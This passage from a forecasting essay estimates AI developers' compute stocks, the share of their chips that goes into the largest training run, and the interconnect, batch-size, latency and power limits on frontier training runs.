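| What Anthropic told investors | September | about 5 GW | about 10 GW |
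| The Information | October | 5 GW | 9.5 GW |
| Anthropic's amended prospectus | November | over 3.5 GW | about twice the 2026 figure |

The September figures come from the report that 华尔街见闻 relayed, and Parekh relays those from The Information. The November figures are in 金融界's *Anthropic招股文件显示，2026年底算力规模预计超3.5吉瓦，明年目标翻倍* (2026).

Part of the difference between 3.5 and 5 GW may come from whether the total includes the computing that cloud companies use to sell access to Anthropic's models. But that computing was only about 10% of Anthropic's total in 2025, too little to explain the whole gap. A company is also legally liable for what it puts in a prospectus, so it has reason to choose a number it is confident of exceeding. The true figure could therefore be well above 3.5 GW.

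If each megawatt added in 2026 supports 1,000 to 1,200 H100e, 3.5 GW would give Anthropic 3.3 to 3.7 million H100e at the end of the year, about 9% of the projected stock of 39 million. With 5 GW, it would have 4.8 to 5.5 million, or 12% to 14% of the stock.

OpenAI has not published a figure for the end of 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on computing during the year, three times as much as in 2025. Because the same computing power keeps getting cheaper, OpenAI's total has probably more than tripled. Growth between threefold and 2025's 4.5-fold would give OpenAI 5.2 to 7.8 million H100e, or 13% to 20% of the stock.

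OpenAI is therefore probably still ahead of Anthropic, and it plans to keep growing quickly. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI expected to have a low double-digit number of gigawatts within a year of the April memo and 30 GW by 2030.

### How uncertain the share is

The middle of the range for OpenAI at the end of 2026 is about 16% of the world's stock. The uncertainty comes mainly from three estimates: OpenAI's chips a year earlier (an interval ratio of 1.75), their growth since then (1.5) and the world's stock (1.7). If the errors in these estimates are independent, the combined ratio is about 2.4, and the share lies between roughly 10.5% and 25%.

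Multiplying this share by the stock and treating their errors as unrelated would exaggerate the uncertainty. The share came from dividing OpenAI's chips by the stock, so if the stock estimate is too high, the share is too low by the same factor, and the two errors cancel. A direct estimate of a developer's chips, when available, is better than multiplying the stock by the share.

No direct estimate exists for a date two years away, and the growth rates add most of the error. Anthropic's possible capacity at the end of 2027 ranges from 7 to 10 GW in the table, a ratio of only 1.4, but those figures are largely plans that assume funding and construction stay on schedule. A wider range is more realistic for the leading developer. Its share could grow by half each year, as OpenAI's did in 2025, or shrink by about 15% a year if it can't get financing or other users outbid it.

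Over two years, that range multiplies the share by 0.7 to 2.25. Combined with the error in the 2026 share, it gives an interval of 10% to 40% for the leader's share at the end of 2028, an interval ratio of about 4. The share of a company chosen in advance is harder to predict than the leader's, because a rival could overtake the company or take over one of its data centers, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1.

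## How much of a developer's computing power goes into its largest run

The run fraction is the share of a developer's chips that its largest training run occupies while it lasts. Developers don't publish this figure, so forecasters infer it from spending figures and cluster sizes, or assume a value based on how a sensible company would divide its chips.

### What else the chips do

Dean's forecast for AI 2027 includes a full breakdown for a leading company, with OpenAI as the model for 2024:

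| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| AI models that help with research | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring the models' output | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Synthetic data is data that one model generates to train another. Dean calls this part of the forecast a best guess, and the last column depends on the AI 2027 scenario, in which AI takes over most of the research.

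Experiments occupy chips for months before a big run starts. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying that a developer wants to be sure its algorithms are right before it risks a large amount of computing on them.

Serving customers and training models compete for chips from hour to hour. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), Anthropic schedules training around the hours when customers use its models most. If the number of chips in a run changes during the day, the run fraction is an average.

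### What the spending figures show

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 computing bill from press reports about documents the company had shown investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving, and $1 billion as one year's share of research computing costs that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts the research computing costs incurred in 2024 at $2 billion. That brings research and development (R&D) to $5 billion and the total to $6.8 billion. The documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

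Epoch AI then estimated how much of the money went to final training runs, meaning the runs that produced the released models. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days of training and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The midpoints of these ranges, on a logarithmic scale, give:

**63,000 H100s × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million**

The final training runs for all of OpenAI's models together cost about $480 million, or 9.6% of its spending on R&D computing and 7% of its total spending on computing. GPT-4.5 alone accounted for about 6% of the total.

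Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made the same comparison for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D computing bills when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They estimated each model's cost by dividing its estimated FLOP by the chips' effective speed and multiplying the resulting chip-hours by a rental price. At the midpoints of their assumptions, a pretraining run of 1e25 FLOP takes 12 million chip-hours and costs $26 million. They compared each bill with the cost of the models released a quarter later, because developers pay for the computing months before a release.

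The table combines their results with Epoch AI's figures for how MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic divided their spending between R&D and serving. The periods differ by a few months, so the last column is approximate.

| Company | Year | R&D as a share of computing bill | Final runs as a share of R&D computing | Final runs as a share of computing bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 74% | 9.6% | 7% |
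| MiniMax | 2025 | 79% | 22.6% | 18% |
| Z.ai | 2024–25 | 95% | 12.3% | 12% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 60% | unknown | unknown |

Each of these percentages covers the final runs of several models, so the largest run's share is smaller. MiniMax's most expensive model was probably Hailuo 02, a video generator that cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. The central estimate of $18 million is 13% of the company's spending on R&D computing. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's percentage falls from 22.6% to 12.2%.

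Denain and Wu suggest that companies that trail the leaders may need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works. MiniMax fits this idea but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it. OpenAI's figure matters most for forecasting the world's largest run because its $5 billion R&D bill was more than twenty times either Chinese company's.

Denain and Wu also caution that a share of spending differs from a share of FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. But spending is the better guide to the run fraction, which is a share of chips, because an idle chip costs as much to rent as a busy one. Utilization is a separate term later in the formula, so a forecaster who first converted the shares to FLOP would count it twice.

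No comparable split exists yet for 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, but that total combines training and serving.

### From a share of the year to a run fraction

GPT-4.5's 6% is a share of everything OpenAI's chips did in a year. The run took only part of that year, so it occupied a larger share of the chips while it lasted:

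**run fraction ≈ share of the year's computing × 12 ÷ length of the run in months**

A training run that uses 6% of a developer's computing for the year and lasts three months occupies 24% of the developer's average fleet during those months. GPT-4.5's training run probably took about four months, which lowers the share to 17%.

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the size of a 90-day run on OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e, at 1e15 FLOP/s each and 40% utilization. A run fraction of 24% gives 1.3e27 FLOP. Using the yearly share of 6% by mistake gives 3.3e26 FLOP, which is too low by a factor of 4. The opposite mistake, taking 24% of what the chips could do in a whole year, gives 5.3e27 FLOP, which is 16 times the other wrong estimate.

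The conversion also assumes that the fleet stays the same size all year, but OpenAI's computing power grew about 4.5-fold in 2025. At that rate, a three-month run that used 6% of the year's computing would occupy 46% of the fleet from January to March, but only 15% from October to December.

Comparing the size of GPT-4.5's cluster with OpenAI's fleet at the time avoids this problem. Epoch AI's power-based estimates have the fleet growing from 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to about 385,000 a year later. If it grew at a constant percentage rate, OpenAI had about 210,000 H100e in mid-July 2024, near the middle of the run. A cluster of 63,000 H100s would then be 30% of the fleet, and the range of 40,000 to 100,000 would be 19% to 48%.

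The spending method gave 17%, and the price of a chip-hour explains most of the gap. At $2.12 an hour, $6.8 billion would rent 366,000 H100s for a year, but the power figures imply an average of about 214,000. If OpenAI spent all the money on those chips, it paid around $3.60 an hour, and GPT-4.5 used 10% of the spending rather than 6%. Dean estimates that OpenAI's fleet averaged 250,000 H100s in 2024, which is between those two fleet sizes. That estimate gives a run fraction of 25%, a reasonable central value for GPT-4.5.

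### The values forecasters chose

The 80% figure in Epoch AI's 2024 forecast depends on the claim that training a model and serving it should take similar amounts of computing. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* defends this claim.

A developer can often reach the same performance in more than one way. It can train a small model on extra data, which reduces the computing needed for each answer. Or it can train the model less and let it reason at length or attempt a question several times, which increases the computing needed for each answer. Suppose that using ten times as much computing for training cuts the computing needed to serve users to a tenth. A lab that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for serving could then switch to 10 and 10 without its users noticing a difference, and its total would fall from 101 units to 20.

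The same reasoning works for other rates of exchange. Let T be the computing spent on training and I the computing spent on serving. If multiplying T by 10^β allows the lab to divide I by 10^α, then a step of size x in that direction changes the total to:

**T × 10^(βx) + I × 10^(−αx)**

At the split that uses the least total computing power, a very small shift between training (T) and serving (I) leaves the total unchanged, so βT = αI. Training should therefore get α ÷ (α + β) of the total. If α and β are equal, that is one half. If ten times as much training cuts the computing power needed for serving by a factor of 100 (β = 1, α = 2), training should get two-thirds. The best split would be more uneven than ten to one only if one of α and β were more than ten times the other, and Epoch AI found no techniques with such extreme rates.

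OpenAI's output in early 2024 fit the prediction. The company was generating about 100 billion tokens (word fragments) a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers at the time trained models on around 10 trillion tokens, and training on a token takes about three times as much computing power as generating one. Training a model therefore took about as much computing power as generating 30 trillion tokens.

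The argument fails if developers have already used up the known ways to save on serving, because serving costs could then keep growing while training stays the same. It also assumes that developers can predict demand, and it leaves out experiments, which mattered most. R&D's share at OpenAI in 2024 was 74%, close to Epoch AI's figure of 80%, but final runs made up only about a tenth of that R&D. Serving's share has also grown since then, and it accounted for 40% of Anthropic's computing bill in 2025.

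Dean's estimate that 40% of computing goes to training is based on OpenAI in 2024. Besides the four-month pretraining run on 100,000 H100s, Dean assumed that OpenAI used an average of 100,000 H100s for two and a half months on reinforcement learning. Together the two jobs used 650,000 chip-months, or 22% of the 3 million that an average fleet of 250,000 H100s provides in a year, so the rest of the 40% has to be other training. The pretraining run took 13% of the year's computing, but it occupied 100,000 of the 250,000 chips while it lasted. Its run fraction was therefore 40%, which happens to equal Dean's figure for all training over a year.

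Dean thought a larger run was unlikely because OpenAI rented from at least three cloud companies, whose data centers probably lacked connections fast enough to train one model together. OpenAI also needed the remaining chips for its other work.

In Nesov's forecast, a developer's largest run uses between 15% and a third of its computing power, depending on the year. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* derives similar shares from the size of the largest training site. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, or 1.0 to 1.25 million H100e. If OpenAI's fleet grows as projected through the end of 2026, the whole site would provide about a third of the company's computing power in mid-2026.

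Josh You of Epoch AI gave Transformer a rough upper limit on the share of a developer's chips that goes into one run. He estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them, and probably more. He said that tying up around half the company's chips for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI needed them for customers and experiments. The article cites an estimate that serving users alone took 44% of OpenAI's computing power.

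### How GPT-5 came to use less compute than GPT-4.5

Each GPT model up to GPT-4.5 used more training compute than the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Around September 2024, they found reinforcement learning methods that taught models to reason, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training could produce an equally good model.

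OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, or continued them on a smaller model until its total training compute passed GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and the materials. The methods need many experiments, which take longer on a large model, and training tasks and data that developers have to design and collect. Anthropic's models were also beating OpenAI's at writing software, so OpenAI had reason not to wait another year.

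OpenAI's total computing power kept growing during this time. Its R&D computing bill was on course to rise from $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. If its fleet grew steadily between the year-end estimates, it reached about 560,000 H100e by April 2025, 2.7 times its size midway through the GPT-4.5 run. If GPT-4.5 used 25% of the fleet and GPT-5 trained around then for about as long, GPT-5 used less than 10%. A forecaster who assumed the share would stay at 25% would have predicted a run well over twice the size of GPT-4.5.

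Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary because post-training had started so small. By one estimate, developers could increase the computing power used for post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, if it started at a hundredth of pretraining's, it would catch up in eight months. After that, post-training could grow only about as fast as the developer's total computing power, and larger pretraining runs would become attractive again. Epoch AI noted that a shortage of good data or reinforcement learning tasks could still hinder this.

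The prediction about GPT-6 was right. GPT-6 Astra's training used nearly 1e27 FLOP, about three times the 3e26 that *Slowdown After 2028* gives as a possible figure for GPT-4.5. That is also close to a size that You had not expected a new pretraining run to reach until 2027, though the GPT-6 figure may include reinforcement learning.

The share of OpenAI's computing power used to train GPT-6 Astra depends on when the run took place. At 1e15 FLOP/s per H100e and 40% utilization, a 90-day run of 1e27 FLOP needs 320,000 H100e. That is 18% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, or about 13% of the fleet it probably had by April 2026. OpenAI's largest runs are therefore growing again, but their share of the fleet may not have returned to GPT-4.5's 25%.

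Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used much smaller runs, of at most 1e26 FLOP. On the same assumptions, a run of 1e26 FLOP would occupy less than 3% of the chips Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

### What counts as one run

Developers now build many models from one pretrained base, so the share of computing power that goes into the largest run depends on what counts as one run. In its estimate for OpenAI, Epoch AI assumed that the first reasoning models (o1, o3 and their variants) added between 1% and 30% to the compute of the GPT-4o models they were probably built on. It assumed that other models derived from GPT-4o together took between 1% and 100% of GPT-4o's original training compute.

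Denain and Wu count pretraining and post-training as part of the final run. To avoid double-counting in a company's total, they count a base model only once if the developer also releases versions built on it. A forecaster of the largest run has to decide whether the run ends at the first release or includes all later training of the same model. In AI 2027, for example, Agent-3 and Agent-4 continue the training of Agent-2.

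Suppose a developer pretrains a model for three months on 20% of its chips, then trains it with reinforcement learning for six months on 10%. Each stage uses as much compute as the whole fleet provides in 0.6 months (20% × 3 and 10% × 6). The run uses 20% of the fleet for three months if it is defined as pretraining alone, or an average of 13% for nine months, and twice the compute, if it includes reinforcement learning. A forecaster who combined the 20% share with the nine-month duration would overestimate even the longer run's compute by 50%. If the fleet grew during those nine months, reinforcement learning would use more compute than pretraining.

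Reinforcement learning also occupies chips for longer per FLOP than pretraining, because the model spends much of the run generating attempts. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilization for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. At the geometric midpoints of these ranges, the same FLOP would occupy chips for two to seven times as long as in pretraining. The run fraction could therefore rise as developers do more reinforcement learning, even if the run's total FLOP stayed the same.

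A developer may use a large model to generate synthetic training data for a smaller one. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's training compute should then include the compute used to train the larger one. For a forecast based on chip supply, leaving it out is simpler, because the forecast already counts that compute as part of the larger model's run.

### A decision more than a constraint

A developer could physically put far more than a quarter of its chips into one run. The number of chips it can connect sets one limit, but most of the limits discussed here are commercial. Taking chips from customers loses revenue the developer needs to pay for the chips, and taking them from experiments risks spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a poor training method.

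A developer also has less reason to train a very large model if it can't serve the model efficiently, even if it has enough chips for the training. Nesov argues in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that efficiently serving a model with trillions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) requires systems with several terabytes of fast memory. Nvidia's older servers have 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes, so a developer that mostly rents them would have trouble serving a model that big efficiently.

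Developers largely choose their run fraction, so it can change within months, as it did between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and better data on chip supply won't help predict the change. The errors are probably also correlated across developers. For example, reasoning methods made post-training a better use of computing power for every lab at once.

The developer with the most chips may not have the largest run. SpaceXAI had about 620,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Putting half of them into one run would have used 310,000 H100e, about the same as 18% of OpenAI's much larger fleet. Grok 4 suggests that SpaceXAI was willing to commit a large share of its chips to one run. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Transformer that the company had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result".

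For a leading developer's largest run, a 90% interval of about 7% to 40% of its computing power is reasonable, with an interval ratio of about 6. The lower end allows for another year like 2025, when OpenAI probably used less than a tenth of its chips for GPT-5. The upper end is the 40% implied by Dean's estimate for 2024, a little below the half that You considered irresponsible. The middle of the interval on a logarithmic scale is 17%, close to the estimates for GPT-6 Astra. An estimate of the largest feasible run should start from the upper end instead, because feasibility doesn't depend on how the developer prefers to use its chips.

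## How many chips can work on one run

A developer can use a million chips for a run and get much less than a million chips' worth of training, because the chips have to exchange results throughout the run. If the exchanges take too long, adding chips does little to speed up training. The size of the largest usable cluster depends on how the developer divides the work among the chips and how fast data can travel between them.

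### Dividing the work

Training is a long series of updates. In each one, the chips run a batch of tokens through the model, calculate how every parameter should change to improve the predictions (the gradient), and make the changes. The next update normally can't start until the previous one finishes.

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes four ways to split a training run across chips. One is data parallelism, in which several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process part of the batch. The groups combine their gradients once per update, so each group receives about two numbers per parameter every update.

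Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside each layer of the model across chips. The chips have to combine partial results several times per layer, so they need the fastest links.

Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips, which pass each token's intermediate results to the next chips in the pipeline. The later chips would sit idle while the first ones work, so developers split the batch into pieces and send them through one after another. In the simplest version, chips in an 8-stage pipeline are idle 47% of the time with 8 pieces and 10% with 64.

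Expert parallelism works for models that send each token through only some of their parameters. Different chips hold different blocks of parameters, called experts, and each token's intermediate results travel to the chip that holds the expert chosen for that token.

Large runs combine these methods because each becomes less efficient the further a developer pushes it. Developers can also divide the work only so finely. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to load one byte from memory, so it needs blocks of roughly 900 by 900 numbers to run at full speed. With much smaller blocks, it spends its time waiting for data from memory.

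### What the links can carry

Inside a server or rack, short cables and dedicated switches connect the chips. Links across a building pass through more switches, and all chips communicating with other servers share those links. In one example from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, a chip can exchange 600 gigabytes a second with others in its server but only 50 with chips elsewhere in the building.

The drop is much larger between sites. In Epoch AI's example, a data center switch has a total capacity of 51.2 terabits per second (Tbps). If 100,000 chips shared that capacity, each would have 0.064 gigabytes per second, almost 800 times less than the 50 gigabytes per second it has inside the building. Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism within a server or rack. Between sites they use data parallelism, which needs only one exchange per update.

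Even one exchange takes a while for a big model. Suppose two sites train a model with 16 trillion parameters and store each number in 8 bits. The standard way of combining gradients sends the data twice:

**2 × 16 trillion × 8 bits ÷ 51.2 Tbps = 5 seconds**

With a small allowance for travel time, the sites could make about 5 million updates in 300 days. Epoch AI assumes batches of 60 million tokens, a size rumored for GPT-4, so the model would see about 300 trillion tokens. That is close to the common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the run would take 3e28 FLOP.

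The largest possible run grows in proportion to the bandwidth between sites, which is easy to add. Developers can lay more fiber and use many switches for each pair of sites, and switches keep getting faster. Epoch AI expects 4,000 to 20,000 Tbps between sites to be achievable by 2030, enough for runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP. Scaling the 3e28 FLOP example in proportion gives 2e30 to 1e31 FLOP, which is within that range.

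Adding fiber doesn't shorten a signal's travel time. Light in a fiber moves at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a signal takes 55 milliseconds to go around an 11,000-kilometer loop connecting major US data centers. Each update needs two trips around the loop, or 110 milliseconds, which allows about 240 million updates in 300 days. With batches of 60 million tokens, the run could reach 6e31 FLOP. Distance alone therefore wouldn't prevent any run forecast for this decade.

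### The critical batch size

Larger batches let developers train on the same data with fewer updates, so delays matter less. But increasing the batch size eventually stops helping, because a larger batch works by giving a more accurate estimate of the gradient, and once that estimate is good enough, more tokens barely improve it.

The critical batch size marks where this happens. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, trained hundreds of models and found that this formula describes the trade-off fairly well:

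**tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + batch size ÷ critical batch size)**

The number of updates is the number of tokens divided by the batch size. For a model that has to reach a given quality, the formula implies:

| Batch size ÷ critical batch size | Tokens needed, relative to the minimum | Updates needed, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.25 |

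Raising the batch size from the critical batch size to four times that size cuts the number of updates by only 38% but takes 2.5 times as many tokens. The additional tokens count toward the run's FLOP but hardly improve the model, so a developer would have little reason to enlarge a run this way.

Delay limits the size of a training run, however many chips the developer has. A larger model needs more tokens, and if the batch can't grow as fast as the number of tokens, the model needs more updates. Each update also takes longer, because a larger model has more layers, which have to run one after another. Above some size, the run no longer fits into the time available.

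Epoch AI estimates the minimum time per layer for chips inside one data center. Each layer involves eight successive matrix multiplications, four on the way forward through the model and four on the way back. Each multiplication takes at least 13.7 microseconds, including the time to combine results across a server of eight GPUs. The total is about 110 microseconds per layer, which Epoch AI rounds up to 120.

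A model with 700 trillion parameters would have roughly 900 layers, so each update would take at least 0.11 seconds. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter in batches of 60 million tokens requires 233 million updates, which would take a little over nine months at that speed and use 6e31 FLOP. The longer delays between servers, about 400 microseconds per layer, reduce the largest nine-month run to 7e30 FLOP. Allowing for uncertainty, and for batches that grow with the cube root of model size, Epoch AI puts the ceiling between 3e30 and 1e32 FLOP.

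### When chips start waiting for data

Chips become less efficient well before a run reaches the latency ceiling. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month runs on H100s and searched for the best combination of the four methods at each size. The chips kept at least 80% of the utilization that a single chip can sustain in runs of up to about 2e28 FLOP. For mixture-of-experts models, they stayed above that level up to 7e28 FLOP.

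More chips still help beyond that point. When bandwidth is the bottleneck, doubling the number of chips typically gives 1.6 to 1.7 times as much computation. More chips stop helping once delays become the bottleneck, at around 2e31 FLOP in these simulations.

The 2e28 limit is only 20 times the size of GPT-6 Astra's training run. If the largest run keeps growing fourfold a year, it will reach that limit in a little over two years. The limit would then affect forecasts from about 2028 on, but there are good reasons to think it is too low.

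One is that it depends heavily on batch size. In the simplified version of the model, the largest efficient run is proportional to:

**(batch size × run length ÷ number of layers)²**

Doubling the run length from three months to six would quadruple the limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph usually assumed batches of 4 million tokens in this version, while Epoch AI assumed 60 million. That 15-fold difference in batch size is squared, so it becomes a 225-fold difference in the size of the run.

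Later measurements support the larger batches. Bergsma and colleagues found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens and doesn't depend on the size of the model. For a model with 100 times as many parameters and tokens, it would be 10 times as large, compared with 4.6 times under the cube-root rule. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also cites evidence that the critical batch size grows mostly with the number of tokens.

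Bergsma and colleagues also quote a formula from an earlier study, with nearly the same growth rate, that gives a critical batch size of about 36 million for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Using that instead of 4 million would raise the 2e28 limit about 80-fold, to 1.6e30 FLOP. The formula comes from a model with only 302 million parameters, so this is a long extrapolation, but the limit would have to be wrong by a large factor to affect runs before 2028.

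Developers can also raise the batch size during a run, because the critical batch size starts small and grows as the model learns. Merrill, Arora and colleagues did this with a 1-billion-parameter model in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025). They needed 43% fewer updates than the original run and got a slightly better model.

Better networks also raise the limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that in a version of the H100 system with faster links between servers, bandwidth stops being the main constraint and delays become one at about 3e30 FLOP. Their work covers chips up to the H100. Nvidia has since moved from servers of 8 GPUs to racks of 72, which gives each chip fast connections to many more chips.

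### Training across several sites

Developers already train models at more than one site. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers, according to Epoch AI, though it isn't clear how far apart they were. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 in 2025, it said it had pretrained the model in multiple data centers at once. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes synchronous data parallelism across multiple data centers. Limiting a run to the largest single building is therefore probably too strict, at least for companies with good network links between their sites.

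Those links have to be fast if the sites exchange gradients after every update. Researchers are developing methods that need far less communication, most of them based on a Google method called DiLoCo. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many updates, and the sites then combine their changes. The copies may diverge in the meantime, which could make the final model worse.

*Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measured this effect on a small language model trained with two groups of chips. It used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

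| Updates between exchanges | Data sent | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 GB | 34.1 |
| 128 | 94 GB | 35.4 |
| 512 | 24 GB | 36.4 |

Exchanging every 128 updates cut the data sent by a factor of about 2,000 and made perplexity 4% worse. With four groups of chips, however, the same interval gave slightly better perplexity than exchanging after every update (33.3 against 34.1), so differences of this size may not mean much.

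*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test so far. The system divides the model into 24 fragments and sends one after each update, so each fragment is synchronized once every 24 updates. The chips keep training while the fragments are sent.

For a model with 5 billion parameters trained across eight sites, they calculated the bandwidth needed to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. Conventional training needs 198 gigabits per second (Gbps) if each update takes one second. Their method needs 3.3 Gbps, or 0.84 Gbps if it also compresses each number to 4 bits. If the requirement grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the 16-trillion-parameter model from the earlier example would need about 630 Tbps with conventional training and 11 Tbps with their method, so the single 51.2 Tbps switch would be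 more than enough for their method.

The 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 on text tests, about the same as the 70.1 for a conventionally trained model. The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across the US at about the same speed as in one data center. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, says that this took links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second and was over 20 times faster than conventional training. But nobody had reserved extra bandwidth for the conventional run, and the paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived".

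Chip failures also slow training less when the chips are in loosely connected groups. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million has a failure every 26 seconds. In a simulation of such a cluster, conventional training that can continue with fewer chips did 58% of the useful work it would have done without failures, while training in eight loosely connected groups did 88%. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) is one attempt to make conventional training more tolerant of failures.

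All these results come from small models. Training a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens takes 3e22 FLOP, about 1/30,000 of GPT-6 Astra's total. *DiLoCoX* (2025) targets models with more than 100 billion parameters and reports training 357 times as fast as a conventional method over slow links, but the speedup is that large mostly because conventional training does so badly on such links.

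The evidence on quality is mixed too. According to *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), most earlier studies compared only how well the models predict text, not how well they do on tasks after further training. Douillard and colleagues note that the study's version of DiLoCo produced worse models than conventional training. In their own tests, going from 2 groups to 16 lowered a small model's average score on vision tests from 36.8 to 33.6.

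However, *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites research in which these methods worked better as models got larger. If that continues, the gap in quality would be smallest for the runs large enough to need several sites. For now, it is safer to assume that the largest runs will use conventional training over fast links, but the new methods are a reason to expect the limit to keep rising.

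The largest training run is unlikely to use volunteers' computers connected over the internet. Epoch AI considers this approach technically feasible but doubts that such projects will gather enough computing power this decade.

### Why one site runs short of power first

Electricity usually limits a run at a single site long before the network does. A gigawatt can power about 1.2 million H100e of Blackwell chips. At 1e15 FLOP/s per H100e and 40% utilization, they could do 3.7e27 FLOP in 90 days. A site would need more than 5 GW for a 90-day run to reach even the conservative limit of 2e28 FLOP from the H100 simulations.

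In 2024, all of Northern Virginia's nearly 300 data centers together had about 5 GW of capacity, and they make up the largest data center hub in the US. Epoch AI expected single campuses of 1 to 5 GW by 2030. Its estimates for 2030, along with the network limits, were:

| Limit | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across many US sites | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Bandwidth between sites | 3e29 to 2e31 |
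| Latency | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Adding power capacity takes years. Epoch AI reported that new transmission lines typically take about 10 years, that new power plants were waiting an average of five years to connect to the grid, and that transformers could take two years to arrive. Laying more fiber between existing sites is cheap and simple in comparison, so a developer that can't get enough power in one place has a good reason to spread the run over several. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that companies are already starting to do this.

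Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (2025) outlines a 10 GW run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers, but Epoch AI expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they try anything like this.

That seems right, because developers can build even the largest sites in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI has also become less concerned about power since 2024. Its *AI energy use* lists a December 2025 article arguing that power is less of a bottleneck in the US than most people think.

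### What a ceiling does to the estimate

Once a run fills the largest usable cluster, additional chips can't make the run bigger. For example, suppose OpenAI has 6.4 million H100e at the end of 2026, the middle of its range, but can use only one site for a run. Suppose also that this site holds 1 million H100e, somewhat more than the largest site did in May. The table assumes a 90-day run, with the same speed and utilization as before.

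| Run fraction | H100e committed | Run with no ceiling | Run at one site | Run at one site, with twice the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 450,000 | 1.4e27 | 1.4e27 | 2.8e27 |
| 17% | 1.1 million | 3.4e27 | 3.1e27 | 3.1e27 |
| 40% | 2.6 million | 8.0e27 | 3.1e27 | 3.1e27 |

Doubling the fleet doubles the smallest run but doesn't change the other two. In those two rows, an error in the chip supply or the developer's share doesn't affect the answer, so the forecaster should focus on estimating the size of the site instead. The developer can still do a larger run at the same site by training for longer or replacing the chips with faster ones.

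At the central run fraction of 17%, the ceiling reduces the run by less than a tenth. It matters much more for estimates of the largest feasible run, which start from a high run fraction. At 40%, being limited to one site would reduce the run by more than 60%. A second site of the same size, with a fast enough link, would double the limited run to 6.2e27 and recover almost two-thirds of that loss.

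Some estimates of the run fraction, including Dean's 40% and some of Nesov's, already allow for the ceiling, so a forecaster who uses one of them shouldn't reduce the run for it again.

For 2026, it is reasonable to assume equal chances of a ceiling of 1 million H100e and of no effective ceiling. Under this assumption, and with an interval of 7% to 40% for the run fraction, the ceiling makes no difference in nearly three-quarters of cases, and the run keeps at least about half its size in 19 cases out of 20. That corresponds to an interval ratio of about 2, but all the error is on one side because a ceiling can only make a run smaller. It lowers the top of the final range and leaves the bottom unchanged.

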